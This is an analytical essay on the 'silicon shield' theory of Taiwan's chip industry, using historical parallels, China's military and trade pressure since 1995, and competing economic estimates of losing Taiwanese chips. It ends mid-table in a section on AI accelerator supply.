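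The shortage caused mass unemployment in Lancashire, the centre of the British cotton industry, but Britain stayed out of the war. Tang Meng Kit, an engineer who compares cotton with chips in Ketagalan Media (2026), gives several reasons. The mills had built up stocks, and merchants found more cotton in Egypt and India, though at a high price. The Emancipation Proclamation, which declared slaves in Confederate territory free, then made helping the South politically very difficult. Britain also bought grain from the North, whose navy it would have had to fight.

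Chips are much harder to replace than cotton. Indian farmers could plant more cotton within a season, while a new fab takes years to build and longer to run well. Taiwan also has a better claim on American help than the Confederacy had on British help, since Washington has armed the island for decades and has strategic reasons to keep it out of Chinese hands. But Britain had a stronger economic case for war in one respect, because breaking the Union's blockade would have released cotton already sitting in Southern warehouses, whereas a war over Taiwan would probably stop the fabs. Britain still chose not to fight, so it is hard to be confident that the United States would go to war over Taiwan's chips.

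Addison, who named the silicon shield, based his theory on Kuwait, but the case supports only half of it. The United States did fight, but dependence on Gulf oil had not deterred Iraq from invading. Iraq and Kuwait together had about a fifth of the world's known oil reserves, and the invasion brought Iraqi troops close to Saudi Arabia's oilfields. Oil was not the only motive for the American response, but it is hard to imagine Washington sending more than 500,000 troops to the Gulf without it.

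But the world's need for Kuwait's oil did not deter Iraq. The United States had no defence treaty with Kuwait, and about a week before the invasion its ambassador told Saddam Hussein, Iraq's leader, that Washington took no position on the border dispute. Saddam apparently did not expect a large American war. A country can be invaded even if it is valuable enough for others to rescue, because deterrence depends on what the attacker expects. China is less likely to make the same mistake, since it has spent decades planning for American intervention.

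Fighting Iraq was also far less dangerous than fighting China would be. Iraq had no nuclear weapons and no great power on its side, and about 150 Americans died in battle. Retreating Iraqi troops set fire to more than 600 oil wells, but crews had put out the fires by November 1991, and within about two years Kuwait was pumping roughly as much oil as before. Replacing TSMC's fabs, and the engineers and suppliers around them, would take much longer.

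### Japan in 1941 and Russia in 2022

Japan went to war in 1941 partly because it depended on foreign oil. It bought about four-fifths of its supply from the United States. When Japanese troops moved into southern Indochina that July, Washington froze Japan's assets, which in practice cut off the oil. Japan had enough in stock to last about two years at most. In December it attacked the American fleet at Pearl Harbor, and over the next few months it captured the oilfields of the Dutch East Indies, now Indonesia.

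Fear of harming its own economy did not restrain Japan, because staying at peace no longer protected its oil supply, which it had already lost. Copeland's main warning about Taiwan is that China's leaders could also conclude that peace no longer protects their supply if the United States cut them off from Taiwanese chips altogether.

The comparison is weakest on what an invader could gain. Dutch crews wrecked many of the wells and refineries before the Japanese arrived, yet by 1943 production was back to about three-quarters of its 1940 level. Japan could restore it because an oilfield needs fairly ordinary equipment and the oil stays in the ground. Pham and Scholten use the same case to show why simple resources attract invaders and chips do not. Japan also needed oil more urgently than China needs the best AI chips. Its navy would have stopped sailing without oil, whereas China's companies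 fall behind without those chips but its missiles and ships still work.

Japan's attack on the oilfields is also evidence against relying on the "broken nest" plan, which aims to deter an invasion by threatening to destroy the fabs. Japan knew that the Dutch might destroy the wells but attacked anyway, and it adapted by using paratroopers at Palembang to try to seize the refineries intact.

Russia's invasion of Ukraine in 2022 is a closer political parallel, because a nuclear power attacked a neighbour whose separate statehood its leader disputed. President Putin invaded even though Russia earned more than half of its government revenue from oil and gas exports and Europe was its main customer for gas. The self-harm argument fails here as its critics predict it would for China, because Putin wanted control of Ukraine more than he feared the losses, and probably expected to win within weeks.

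Copeland thinks the energy trade may even have encouraged Putin to invade. Russia supplied about 40% of the European Union's natural gas, and Europeans had kept buying it after Russia annexed Crimea in 2014, so Putin had reason to think they would accept another invasion. He also had reason to hurry, because geologists had found a field in eastern Ukraine in 2010 that held an estimated two trillion cubic metres of gas, and Shell had agreed to develop it. Ukraine could have ended its dependence on Russian gas and competed with Russia for European customers. Copeland treats these motives as secondary to Putin's fear of NATO and his wish to rebuild an empire.

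China's position differs from Russia's because China would lose a supplier rather than a customer. Russia redirected much of its energy trade after 2022, and Pham and Scholten call the disruption manageable. A country that loses its only source of an advanced chip has no other supplier to turn to. China also imports much of its oil and other raw materials, and Copeland expects that sanctions as broad as those on Russia would devastate its economy.

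But the Russian case shows how dependence on the attacker can weaken the response. China made more than 80% of the world's electric batteries and more than 90% of its solar cells in 2023, according to Demir. Governments that need Taiwan's chips also need Chinese goods, and Beijing might hope, as Putin did, that dependence would keep other countries from reacting strongly. Putin underestimated Europe's reaction, although no Western country sent troops to fight.

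### Taiwan's chip curbs on South Africa

Taiwan briefly tried to use its chips as a weapon against South Africa, which had downgraded Taiwan's representative office, in effect its embassy, and demanded that it move from Pretoria, the capital, to Johannesburg. The Citizen's *Good news as Taiwan suspends curbs on chip export to SA* (2025) attributes South Africa's decision to Chinese pressure. On 23 September 2025 Taiwan announced that companies would need approval to export most chips to South Africa. Taiwan had never imposed chip controls on a country by itself, according to BusinessTech's *Taiwan hits pause on South African restrictions* (2025). O'Kane's *Taiwan pauses proposed South Africa export controls* (2025) reports that the list covered 47 products.

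Taiwan suspended the plan two days later. Its foreign ministry said South Africa had asked for talks. African Business' *Taiwan hits South Africa with chip export controls* (2025) reports another motive, concern that political interference in the chip trade could damage confidence in TSMC. Both explanations may be true. The curbs probably never stopped a shipment, since Crest Africa's *Taiwan Halts Planned Semiconductor Export Restrictions on South Africa* says they were due to start in late November, though some headlines said Taiwan had "imposed" them.

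If the ministry's account is right, the threat led South Africa to offer talks within two days, though an offer to talk is not a change of policy. South Africa is also an easy target that makes few electronics and cannot retaliate as China could. Many of the listed products were probably ordinary ones, such as diodes, that it could buy elsewhere.

In 2019, after a South Korean ruling on compensation for the Second World War, Japan began requiring export licences for three chipmaking materials bound for South Korea. South Korea bought close to 90% of its photoresist, the light-sensitive film for wafers, from Japan, and Demir writes that South Korean firms had no alternative supplier. The restrictions still lasted until 2023, and South Korea used the time to develop its own suppliers. If Taiwan slowed chip exports to China, as the Global Taiwan Institute's "silicon dagger" proposal recommends,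 it would risk the same response from China on a larger scale.

The silicon shield doesn't require Taiwan to withhold chips, because a war would stop the supply whatever Taipei wanted. Withholding them in smaller disputes could weaken the shield, since customers who fear political interruptions have another reason to buy elsewhere. Vaswani (2025), by contrast, argues in *Taiwan Should Play Its Chips Card More Often* that Taiwan should use its technological lead to gain diplomatic influence soon, before Chinese pressure isolates it further. In November 2025 the foreign minister, Lin Chia-lung, said that the government was assessing chip controls among other measures but that he hoped not to need them, according to Bloomberg's *Taiwan Says It Is Assessing the Future Use of Chip Export Curbs* (2025).

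## China's conduct toward Taiwan since 1995

Since 1995 China has fired missiles near and over Taiwan, surrounded the island with ships and aircraft, and restricted its trade, but it has not attacked. If fear of losing chips restrained Beijing, the pressure should have eased as China's need for them rose and increased as that need fell. The pressure has changed more with politics than with China's need for chips, although China has not restricted Taiwan's chip exports.

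### The missile crisis of 1995–96

In May 1995 the Clinton administration agreed to let Taiwan's president, Lee Teng-hui, visit his old university, Cornell. This broke with more than 25 years of American practice, and Beijing saw it as a step toward Taiwan's independence. In July China fired six missiles into the sea about 100 miles from Taiwan. In November, before Taiwan's legislative election, its forces practised for a landing on a Taiwanese-held island. By the end of February 1996 China had massed more than 100,000 troops in Fujian, the province opposite Taiwan.

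The next month, before Taiwan's first direct presidential election, China fired missiles into waters off the island's two largest port cities. One passed over Taipei, according to the Global Taiwan Institute (2021). Washington ordered two aircraft carriers to the area on 10 March. China fired its last missile three days later and then held a joint exercise of its ground, air and naval forces. The crisis ended after the election, which Lee won.

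The political scientist Robert Ross interviewed American officials and Chinese policy advisers for *The 1995–96 Taiwan Strait Confrontation* (2000). He concludes that Beijing wanted to frighten Taipei away from independence and make Washington stop encouraging it. William Perry, the American defence secretary, said at the time that it would be "a dumb thing" for China to attack Taiwan and that China could not invade. Chinese diplomats assured Washington that China did not intend to attack.

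China probably neither planned an invasion nor could have carried one out, which weakens Addison's claim that the silicon shield prevented one. China also had little use for Taiwan's best chips in 1996, when its own electronics industry was small and TSMC was only nine years old. The crisis suggests that China takes American forces seriously. But Ross argues that Washington sent the carriers to protect its reputation with its Asian allies, a motive unrelated to chips.

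### The exercises of 2022 to 2025

In August 2022 Nancy Pelosi, then Speaker of the US House of Representatives, visited Taipei. China responded with several days of live-fire drills around the island and fired ballistic missiles, some over Taiwan. It has since held five large named exercises. The table lists the political events that preceded them and counts from *PLA Justice Mission 2025 Further Rehearses Taiwan Invasion Operations* (Tang, 2026), which were compiled from Taiwan's defence ministry. A sortie is one flight by one aircraft. The vessel figures are sums of daily counts, so the same ship can be counted more than once.

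| Exercise | What came shortly before | Days | Sorties | Vessels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Joint Sword, April 2023 | Taiwan's president met Pelosi's successor in California | 3 | 232 | 32 |
| Joint Sword 2024A, May 2024 | Lai Ching-te became president | 2 | 111 | 46 |
| Joint Sword 2024B, October 2024 | Lai's National Day speech | 1 | 153 | 14 |
| Strait Thunder 2025A, April 2025 | Lai called China a "foreign hostile force" | 2 | 135 | 38 |
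| Justice Mission 2025, December 2025 | Washington approved $11.1 billion of arms for Taiwan | 3 | 210 | 48 |

The defence publisher Janes calls Justice Mission the largest and most complex exercise since August 2022. Tang thinks its scale was ordinary, but that Chinese forces rehearsed for the first time how to seize eastern Taiwan and the Penghu Islands in the Taiwan Strait. Tang infers the Penghu part from where rockets landed and which services took part. Another 17 rockets landed north of the port of Keelung, and Taiwan's defence ministry called this the closest Chinese live-fire exercise ever, according to The Aviationist (2025).

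China also held back in some ways. It did not halt commercial shipping, nobody reported Chinese crews boarding Taiwanese ships, and the exercise zones stayed well away from Japan's islands. Tang attributes this to a wish not to alarm Washington and Tokyo. There is no evidence that concern for the chip trade was a further reason, though it could have been.

The timing of Justice Mission is also hard to reconcile with the self-harm argument. Three weeks earlier, President Trump had announced that Nvidia could sell its H200 accelerator to China. The prospect of more chips from TSMC should have made Beijing slightly more careful, yet it held one of its biggest exercises. The arms package explains the timing much better.

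### Fewer flights and more ships in 2026

China flew fewer military aircraft around Taiwan in 2026. Monthly figures in *Strait Snapshot, November 2026 Update* (Connell, 2026) add up to 2,558 sorties from January to November. November was the busiest month, with 294 sorties, but that was 27% below November 2025 and 30% below November 2024.

Naval activity was heavier. In early November China massed more than 100 navy and coast guard vessels in the region and simulated attacks on cities, including Taiwan's. An anonymous senior Taiwanese security official said the deployment was larger than Justice Mission's, according to AsiaOne's *China stages unannounced Pacific drills in 'silent intimidation' of Taiwan, officials say* (2026). China called its aircraft carrier's part in the activity routine. *What China's Recent Military Surge Was—and Wasn't* (Yang, 2026) concludes that several operations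 probably overlapped, which would make the activity a poor measure of pressure on Taiwan alone.

The flights closely followed the diplomatic calendar. During the week around a summit of Pacific leaders in Shenzhen, where Trump and Xi were due to meet, Connell counts an average of four aircraft a day, compared with 49 on 2 November. There were none on 28 November, when Taiwan held local elections.

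China's dependence on Taiwan's chips is harder to track. The table uses the share of Taiwan's exports of chips and data-processing units that went to China and Hong Kong, as published by the data site Voronoi.

| Period | Share going to China and Hong Kong | Main military pressure |
|---|---|---|
| 1995–96 | No comparable figure, but little advanced-chip trade | Missiles near two ports, more than 100,000 troops in Fujian |
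| 2022 | 57% (average for 2017–22) | Missiles over Taiwan, live-fire zones around it |
| 2025 | 30.9% | Two named exercises |
| 2026 | Not yet available | No named exercise, fewer flights, more than 100 vessels in November |

China's falling share overstates how much the country has reduced its dependence on Taiwan. Sales to the United States rose sharply because of AI, so China's share could fall even if it bought as much as before. Focus Taiwan reports that Taiwan's exports of all goods to China and Hong Kong rose 13.2% in 2025, to $170 billion. The share is also a better measure of how much Taiwan's chipmakers need Chinese customers than of how much China needs their chips.

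With these limits, the comparison gives the self-harm argument little support. China pressed Taiwan hard both when it needed few Taiwanese chips and when it needed many. The named exercises began after Washington cut China off from the best AI chips in October 2022, as the argument predicts. But each exercise followed a political event that Beijing disliked, and Chinese military flights near Taiwan fell in 2026, a year when Trump held back arms sales and met Xi repeatedly.

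### What China's trade penalties left alone

China has also punished Taiwan through trade. In March 2021 it stopped buying Taiwanese pineapples, after previously buying more than 90% of those Taiwan exported. It later banned other fruit and grouper, a farmed fish. During Pelosi's visit it suspended imports of citrus fruit, some fish, and products from more than 100 food companies. It also stopped selling Taiwan natural sand, which Taiwan used mostly for concrete and chipmakers did not need.

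In 2024 China ended tariff cuts it had granted under a 2010 trade agreement, on 12 petrochemicals and then on 134 other goods, including textiles and machinery. China cited pests, banned chemicals or missing paperwork in its notices on food, and Taiwan's own restrictions on Chinese goods in those on tariffs. None of these measures covered chips.

The chip trade continued through the 2022 crisis. Taiwan's total chip exports rose 18.4% that year, according to TechSpot. Gao reports from Chinese customs data that China's chip imports from all countries fell 3.9% to $416 billion, but that chips were still its largest import. Weak demand in China and American export controls can explain the fall without any Chinese penalty on Taiwan.

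The absence of chips from the tariff notices is weaker evidence than it seems, because China charges no tariff on most chips under a World Trade Organization agreement and so had no preferential rate to withdraw. To punish Taiwan's chipmakers, Beijing would have had to ban or tax their products outright, which it has chosen not to do.

Self-interest is enough to explain why China has banned Taiwanese pineapples but not chips. It can easily do without the pineapples, while a chip ban would close Chinese factories. In its 2020 dispute with Australia, it likewise restricted wine, barley and coal but kept buying iron ore, which it could not replace. China will restrict chips when it has another source. In 2023 it barred operators of important infrastructure from buying Micron's memory chips, which South Korean firms could also supply.

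China's treatment of Taiwan's older chips could help show whether it spares chips from trade restrictions purely out of self-interest. According to research published by the Federal Reserve (2025), China had 30% of the world's capacity for chips at 28 nm and above in late 2023, twice Taiwan's share, but none at 5 nm and below, where Taiwan had 52%. If self-interest were the only reason, Beijing would be freer to restrict Taiwan's older chips while still buying the advanced ones. If it also kept buying older chips that its own fabs could replace, a deliberate policy of protecting the chip trade would become more plausible.

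Beijing has been less protective of the supply of materials that Taiwan's fabs need. Its germanium exports to Taiwan had fallen to zero by 2024, and it controls exports of rare earths, a group of metals used in electronics and magnets. News outlets reported in October 2026 that TSMC had asked suppliers to look for alternatives. A Chinese spokesperson responded that the controls were meant to "regulate exports" rather than "prohibit exports", according to Global Times' *Chinese mainland spokesperson slams reports of TSMC asking suppliers to assess alternatives* (2026). China applies these controls to many countries, so they are weak evidence of a campaign against Taiwan, but they show that Beijing will accept some risk to Taiwan's chip production.

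China's decision to spare chips in a trade dispute is also a poor guide to whether it would go to war. A government that won't close its own factories over an American politician's visit might still do so to prevent Taiwan's independence.

### What Chinese speakers have said

Chen Wenling's 2022 call to seize TSMC is the most quoted Chinese statement on chips and force. Chen was chief economist of a state-backed think tank, the China Center for International Economic Exchanges, and had earlier worked in the State Council's research office. Someone in that position can put ideas before officials but has no say over military plans. Chen also made the call conditional, saying China must take Taiwan if the West imposed sanctions as destructive as those on Russia, and complained that TSMC was moving production to the United States.

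McKinney's second example is the columnist Chen Feng, who called Taiwan's chip industry a possible "springboard for China's economic transformation". Chen Feng holds no office that would give the remark authority. The column's headline was about the prospects for peaceful unification, so the remark may show a desire for the industry without a desire to go to war for it.

The broken nest proposal drew a more official reply in December 2021, when the Taiwan Affairs Office, the Chinese government department that handles relations with Taiwan, published a full-page rebuttal on its website. McKinney, who co-wrote the proposal and so is not neutral, says the rebuttal relied on quotations from the *China Times*, a Taiwanese newspaper whose owner has large business interests in China. The rebuttal shows that the office disliked the idea, but gives little evidence of whether the threat would deter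 China's leaders.

The office's spokespeople have talked about chips often in 2026, at regular briefings where they present the government's approved position:

| Date | Subject | Response |
|---|---|---|
| 17 June | Reported plan in Taipei to make unauthorised AI chip exports to China a crime | It would speed up the loss of Taiwan's main industrial advantages |
| 8 July | TSMC's investment in the United States | Taiwan's ruling party was using it as a "token of allegiance" to Washington |
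| 21 October | Trump's public remarks about TSMC | The industry's strengths are a shared asset of Taiwan's people |
| 4 November | Possible new limits on Taiwan's chip exports | Attempts to block China's development will never stop it |
| 2 December | A reported $22.6 billion TSMC project in Texas | Moving advanced production abroad will hollow out Taiwan's industry |

Xinhua reported the June and November remarks in *Taiwan's DPP slammed for reported plan to tighten AI chip exports* (2026) and *Mainland slams Taiwan's DPP authorities for sacrificing island's interests to follow U.S* (2026). Global Times reported the July remarks in *Taiwan island’s DPP authorities assists US in seizing the island’s competitive industries* (2026). The Chinese news site Guancha and the state broadcaster China Central Television reported the October and December remarks.

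In these remarks, Beijing neither threatens to seize the fabs nor admits that losing them would restrain China. But it does object to TSMC's expansion in America. If its leaders thought American dependence on Taiwan was a serious obstacle to an attack, they might quietly welcome factories that reduced it. They may object because they hope to gain the industry intact through peaceful unification. The simplest explanation is that many Taiwanese worry about losing TSMC, so Beijing can use the subject to attack their government.

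Xi has far more authority than any of these speakers. AsiaOne reports that in a major speech on Taiwan on 12 November 2026, he urged peaceful "reunification" and did not mention force. But he could have given the same speech whether he was planning a long wait or a surprise attack.

### Why peace does not prove deterrence

*Closing the Deterrence Gap in the Taiwan Strait* (McKinney and Hinck, 2025) divides the reasons for peace into constraints, which would have made an attack fail, and restraints, which made waiting more attractive. The constraints included American control of the seas until about 2014 and Taiwan's stronger air force until about 2003. The restraints included growing trade and the silicon shield, which the paper dates from 2000 to 2022.

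If these dates are right, the shield had little chance to matter. They argue that China could not have invaded successfully until recently, and that most of the constraints had gone by 2016. This leaves about six years, until 2022, in which China might have been able to win and the shield was still working. China has not attacked in the four years since then, so either something else must be restraining it now or the shield has lasted longer than they think.

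A calculation shows how little can be learned from peace alone. Suppose the yearly chance of war is 2% without a silicon shield and 1% with one. The chance of 25 years of peace is then 0.98²⁵, or 60%, without the shield and 0.99²⁵, or 78%, with it. Someone who began by thinking the shield was as likely to work as not should afterwards put the chance that it works at

0.78 / (0.78 + 0.60) = 57%

Even a shield that halved the risk of war would be hard to detect this way.

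Peace has other possible explanations. Crossing the strait under fire would be extremely difficult, and American forces might intervene for reasons unrelated to chips. China's leaders may still expect to gain Taiwan peacefully, perhaps after an election there brings a friendlier party to power. According to S. Philip Hsu's *U.S. Extended Deterrence and China's Gray-Zone Tactics Against Taiwan* (2026), Xi has removed so many senior officers that several of the military's most important posts were empty or had only acting holders in 2026. New commanders would need time to learn to run an operation as complicated as an invasion.

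Internal Chinese documents would be the most helpful evidence of whether chips have deterred Beijing. McKinney and Hinck say there is no "smoking gun" evidence of its intentions. Minutes showing that Chinese leaders postponed an attack after reading an estimate of chip losses would strongly support the self-harm argument, while plans based on the assumption that America would fight to save TSMC would support the intervention argument. Historians learned much about Saddam Hussein's thinking from recordings that American forces captured in 2003, but comparable Chinese records may stay secret for decades.

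Until then, researchers have to rely on China's conduct as evidence. If China stockpiled Taiwanese chips well beyond what its factories needed, it might be trying to reduce the losses it fears from a war. Military plans that kept missiles away from the fabs would suggest that Beijing hoped to use the fabs itself. If China became bolder soon after a change in chip supply, while Taiwanese politics and American forces in the region stayed the same, that would also be evidence that chips affect its decisions.

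### Pressure short of war

A threat that deters an invasion may do nothing to stop smaller moves. Suppose that a campaign of coast guard inspections gained China 10 points of political value, cost it 3 points in lost trade, and carried a 5% chance of an American intervention worth 100 points. Under the decision rule this comes to

10 − 3 − (0.05 × 100) = +2

China would go ahead, even though an invasion in the base example is worth −10.

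China has been expanding this kind of pressure. In the first eleven months of 2026, by Connell's count, its coast guard made 72 incursions into waters that Taiwan administers or claims, including patrols east of the island in November. Analysts think Beijing is trying to make a wider range of operations seem routine, according to CNA's *‘Extraordinary confluence’* (2026). The Institute for the Study of War (2025) concluded from the Justice Mission exercise that in a blockade, the coast guard would probably stop civilian ships and call it "law enforcement".

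Hsu considers a blockade, a quarantine (inspections that stop or turn back some ships) or the cutting of undersea cables more likely than an invasion in the near future. In its exercises, China has mostly practiced surrounding Taiwan and closing its ports, and has practiced landings less. Taiwan is also less prepared for these measures than for an invasion. It imports most of its energy, its coast guard is badly outnumbered, and sending the navy against what China calls policing could make Taiwan look like the aggressor.

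Chips may still limit how far such a campaign goes. China could let finished chips leave and fab materials enter, avoiding most of the losses that are supposed to deter it. But a blockade that stopped fuel would eventually stop the fabs too, and the losses would grow the longer it lasted. The silicon shield might therefore discourage a long blockade more than a short one, provided Taiwan could hold out. To help Taiwan hold out, Hsu recommends satellite links, ships to repair cables, and American help with restarting two nuclear power plants, which President Lai proposed in March 2026.

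## Estimates of what losing Taiwan's chips would cost

The best-known forecast of a war over Taiwan puts the first-year cost at about a tenth of the world's output. That figure includes cancelled trade, closed ports and falling share prices as well as missing chips. The silicon shield depends only on the losses the world would avoid if it could get its chips elsewhere. Estimates of those losses differ enormously, mostly because economists make different assumptions about how well factories would cope without Taiwanese chips.

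### The main estimates

Bloomberg Economics, the research arm of the news company, estimated in January 2024 that a war over Taiwan would cost about $10 trillion, far more than the war in Ukraine, the COVID-19 pandemic or the global financial crisis, according to The Day's *Price tag for a war over Taiwan*. Insurance Journal reprinted a February 2026 update that puts the total at $10.6 trillion, or 9.6% of world GDP, for a year-long war in which China invades and the United States intervenes. Bloomberg's economists chose a year for simplicity, although they thought a war of a few months was plausible.

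By the economists' count, Taiwan has 62% of the world's capacity for cutting-edge logic chips and 31% for less advanced ones. They assumed that each industry's output would fall in line with its chip supply, because a chip can be a "golden screw", a part that production can't continue without. In a blockade, output of smartphones and other advanced electronics would fall by 60%, and output of cars and home electronics by 30%. In a war, China would also stop exporting its own older chips, and output outside China would fall by 75% for advanced electronics and 65% for cars and home electronics. The economists then used input-output tables to trace the effect on suppliers, such as metal producers that sell to car factories.

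They also included the end of all trade between the United States and China, 50% tariffs between China and America's allies, disrupted Asian ports, and a financial shock about as large as the one after Russia's invasion of Ukraine. They assumed Taiwan itself would lose 40% of its GDP in a war, basing the figure on other modern conflicts rather than modeling it.

Rhodium Group's *The Global Economic Disruptions from a Taiwan Conflict*, based on research from 2022, estimates that a blockade stopping all of Taiwan's trade would put well over $2 trillion of economic activity at risk each year, excluding the effects of sanctions and fighting. About $1.6 trillion of that is revenue of companies that use Taiwanese chips. Rhodium assumed that an industry that gets 35% of its chips from TSMC, for example, would lose 35% of its revenue. Another $565 billion is Taiwan's other trade, and $270 billion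 is Chinese trade that banks would stop financing. Rhodium does not present the total as a loss of GDP or break it down by country.

In a confidential 2022 report for the Semiconductor Industry Association, McKinsey estimated the effect of losing the chips alone. American output would fall by 11%, or $2.5 trillion, and Chinese output by 16%, or $2.8 trillion, according to Mickle's *The looming Taiwan chip disaster that Silicon Valley has long ignored*. Outsiders cannot check the method, and the association was lobbying for chip subsidies that year. The Hudson Institute, an American think tank, describes another study that found a disruption could affect as much as $1.6 trillion, or 8% of American GDP, though not all of that would necessarily be lost.

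In 2023, staff at the US International Trade Commission estimated much milder effects. According to ITIF, they estimated that a major disruption would raise the price American producers pay for logic chips by 59%, and that American fabs could increase output by at most 5%. These estimates cover prices rather than GDP, but AEI, another think tank, puts all American chip imports in 2024 at $40 billion. Even if the 59% increase applied to all of them, the extra cost would be about $24 billion, less than 0.1% of GDP.

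At the other extreme, Collins and Erickson, who wrote the scenario of a forced sale of TSMC, think a major chip disruption could cost the world as much as the Second World War or more (cited in Franklin 2024, *Coercive Annexation of Taiwan by the People's Republic of China*).

The table gives the losses as shares of GDP in the first year, except where it gives dollars.

| Estimate | Scenario | World | China | United States | Taiwan |
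|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bloomberg, 2024 | War | 10% | 16.7% | 6.7% | 40% |
| Bloomberg, 2026 | War | 9.6% | 11% | 6.6% | 40% |
| Bloomberg, 2026 | Blockade | 5.3% | 8.9% | 3.2% | 12.5% |
| McKinsey, 2022 | Taiwan's chips lost | Not public | 16% | 11% | Not public |
| Rhodium, 2022 | Blockade | Over $2 trillion at risk | No estimate | No estimate | No estimate |

Bloomberg's estimate of China's loss in a war fell by more than five percentage points between its two versions. *Costly Conflict*, from the United States Institute of Peace, gives the earlier figure. The Columbian reports that the earlier version projected a 62% fall in car and home-electronics output, because factories would lose chips from China, Japan and South Korea as well as Taiwan. In the newer version, China keeps its own chips at home, so its factories face a shortfall of only 30%. That assumption may explain much of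 the change, since China's economy did not become that much safer in two years.

Bloomberg's estimate that a blockade would cost Taiwan 12.5% of its GDP looks too low. Chips contribute around a fifth of Taiwan's GDP, according to DW's *Taiwan's AI surge fuels global power, amid growing risks* (2026), so losing a year of chip exports alone could cost more than that. Bloomberg used trade data from 2022, when the AI boom had hardly begun.

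### How a missing chip stops a car

Suppose a $40,000 car contains a $50 chip that only one factory makes. If the chip's price tripled, the car would cost $100 more to build, or 0.25% of the car's price. If the carmaker could not get the chip at all, it could not finish the car and would lose a $40,000 sale, 800 times the chip's original price.

Multiplying every missing chip by 800 would overstate the loss, because a car needs many chips. If 20 of them come from Taiwan, losing all 20 stops only one car. Adding up companies' lost revenues also overstates the loss, because it counts the value of the parts more than once. If a carmaker buys $30,000 of parts for each $40,000 car, the carmaker and its suppliers together lose $70,000 in sales when one car isn't built, but the economy loses only the $40,000 car.

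Companies also save scarce chips for their most valuable products. Suppose a factory makes 50 cars worth $60,000 each and 50 worth $20,000, for a total of $4 million. If it has enough chips for only 90 of them, it can drop ten of the cheaper cars and lose $200,000, so a 10% shortage of chips cuts the value of its output by 5%. Some of that loss is only a delay, because workers can park an unfinished car and add the chip when it arrives.

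*Supply Chain Disruptions, the Structure of Production Networks* (Elliott and Jackson, 2025) applies the same reasoning to the whole economy, using the example of a 5% shock to the $500 billion world market for integrated circuits. In the long run, when buyers have found other sources, the shock costs about 5% of what they spend on chips, or $25 billion. In the short run, it stops production of 5% of the final goods that need chips. Those goods are worth about $5 trillion, so the loss is $250 billion, ten times the long-run cost.

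The short-run figure is an upper limit. The loss is smaller if some producers have a second supplier or a design that uses a different chip, and it shrinks as rising prices direct chips to the most valuable uses. The loss reaches the limit when every producer of a good needs the same input and all suppliers of that input fail together. This is nearly the case for AI accelerators. It is less often the case for cars, which mostly use older chips that several countries make.

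Bloomberg's assumption that output falls in proportion to chip supply, which it applies for a full year, is therefore close to the worst case. The trade commission's price increase is closer to the long-run case. The effects of a real halt would probably start near Bloomberg's case and move toward the commission's, but no one knows how fast.

Estimates also differ in which losses they include. In 2021 the Semiconductor Industry Association put the cost of a one-year halt at $42 billion for Taiwanese chipmakers and up to $500 billion for electronics makers, according to the Taipei Times. The second figure is larger because it includes the products that companies could not finish. Models that start from American chip imports leave out the chips inside imported phones, computers and dishwashers, because trade data do not record them as chips. AEI estimates that roughly a tenth of the world's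 chips enter the United States this way.

Bloomberg's figures for Taiwan's share of capacity, 62% and 31%, are also higher than the 52% and 15% that the Federal Reserve published for late 2023. The two sources divide chips differently, but if 15% is closer to the true share for the older chips that carmakers use, Bloomberg's estimate of a 30% cut in carmakers' output is about twice as large as it should be.

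### Shortages since 1999

On 21 September 1999 an earthquake killed about 2,400 people in central Taiwan and cut power to the fabs in Hsinchu. Memory prices jumped, but the fabs suffered little structural damage. Electricity returned within days, most fabs were close to normal output within a few weeks, and the halt had little effect on the world economy. The earthquake shows that stocks can cover a short halt, but it is weak evidence about a long one, and Taiwan made a much smaller share of the world's advanced chips then.

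Japan's 2011 earthquake is better evidence of how losses spread. Damage in the disaster area took less than 0.1 percentage points off Japan's growth, but the total effect was about 0.47 points, according to research that Elliott and Jackson cite. Most of the loss reached other regions through suppliers and customers. The same research found that the effect faded slowly over the following year.

The chip shortage of 2021 is the closest precedent. A surge in demand during the pandemic, a drought in Taiwan and a factory fire all contributed. Rhodium Group notes that car production fell by around 13% in Europe, including nearly 20% in Germany and over 25% in Italy. These falls happened because chip supply did not keep up with demand, even though the world made more chips than the year before. Carmakers had cancelled orders early in the pandemic, and other customers had taken their place. Bloomberg's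 assumed 30% cut in car output during a blockade does not look extreme next to Germany's fall of nearly 20%.

But the shortage also showed how companies adapt. Carmakers left out features such as heated seats, rewrote software to work with other chips, and kept the chips they had for their most profitable models. President Biden's economic adviser Brian Deese estimated that the shortage cost the United States about 1% of GDP in 2021, when the economy grew strongly. Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo warned that losing Taiwan's chips altogether would mean "a deep and immediate recession", according to Fortune (2022). Both were arguing for chip subsidies, but it is reasonable to expect a loss several times larger than that of 2021 if Taiwan's whole output disappeared.

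### The Iran war and Taiwan's energy

The 2026 war with Iran affected the fabs' supplies rather than their customers. Taiwan imports about 96% of its energy, and gas generates nearly half of its electricity. Before the war, roughly a third of that gas came from Qatar through the Strait of Hormuz, which Iran closed at the end of February. Taiwan requires gas importers to stock only about 11 days of supply. Qatar is also one of the largest sources of helium, which fabs use to cool wafers.

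The consultancy Oxford Economics estimated that a sudden drop in gas supply typically cuts Taiwan's industrial output by about 0.5% immediately, according to Asia Business Daily's *Prolonged Iran War Could Lead to Power Shortages*. Chip output falls by less because fabs get electricity first. During a gas failure in 2017 and a power plant failure in 2021, the cuts fell on other users.

This estimate is based on past shocks, not on data from 2026. But orders for AI accelerators were filling TSMC's advanced production lines in the middle of the year, so shortages of gas and helium probably had little effect on those lines. In July Taiwan's economics ministry, which had an interest in reassuring customers, dismissed a warning that an interruption to the island's energy could devastate the world economy. The warning came from Pat Gelsinger, a former head of Intel (Focus Taiwan, *MOEA says Taiwan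 supply chain resilient amid Gelsinger warning*, 2026).

The Hormuz closure was also a milder test than a blockade would be. Taiwan could replace Qatari gas by paying more for gas from Australia or the United States, but in a blockade Chinese warships would stop tankers from any country. The government could keep the fabs running for some weeks on coal and renewable power by cutting off other users. That would be hard to sustain while homes and hospitals were short of electricity, and the fabs would still need imported chemicals.

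### What a halt would do to AI

Bloomberg expects chip inventories to run out within weeks of a full blockade, but McKinsey thought many of the biggest American technology companies could operate for several months, according to Mickle. AI accelerators would probably run out sooner than ordinary chips. Demand for them exceeds supply, so buyers tend to install them as soon as they arrive, and unfinished accelerators would be stuck in Taiwan.

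Epoch AI estimates Nvidia's 2026 output at the equivalent of 23 million H100 accelerators. If output kept growing 2.5-fold a year, it would reach the equivalent of 57.5 million in 2027. The table spreads that total over the year and shows how much output a halt beginning on 1 January 2027 would remove if nothing replaced the lost chips.

| Quarter of 2027 | Computing power not delivered (million H100-equivalents) | Total so far |
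|---|---|---|
| First | 9.9 | 9.9 |
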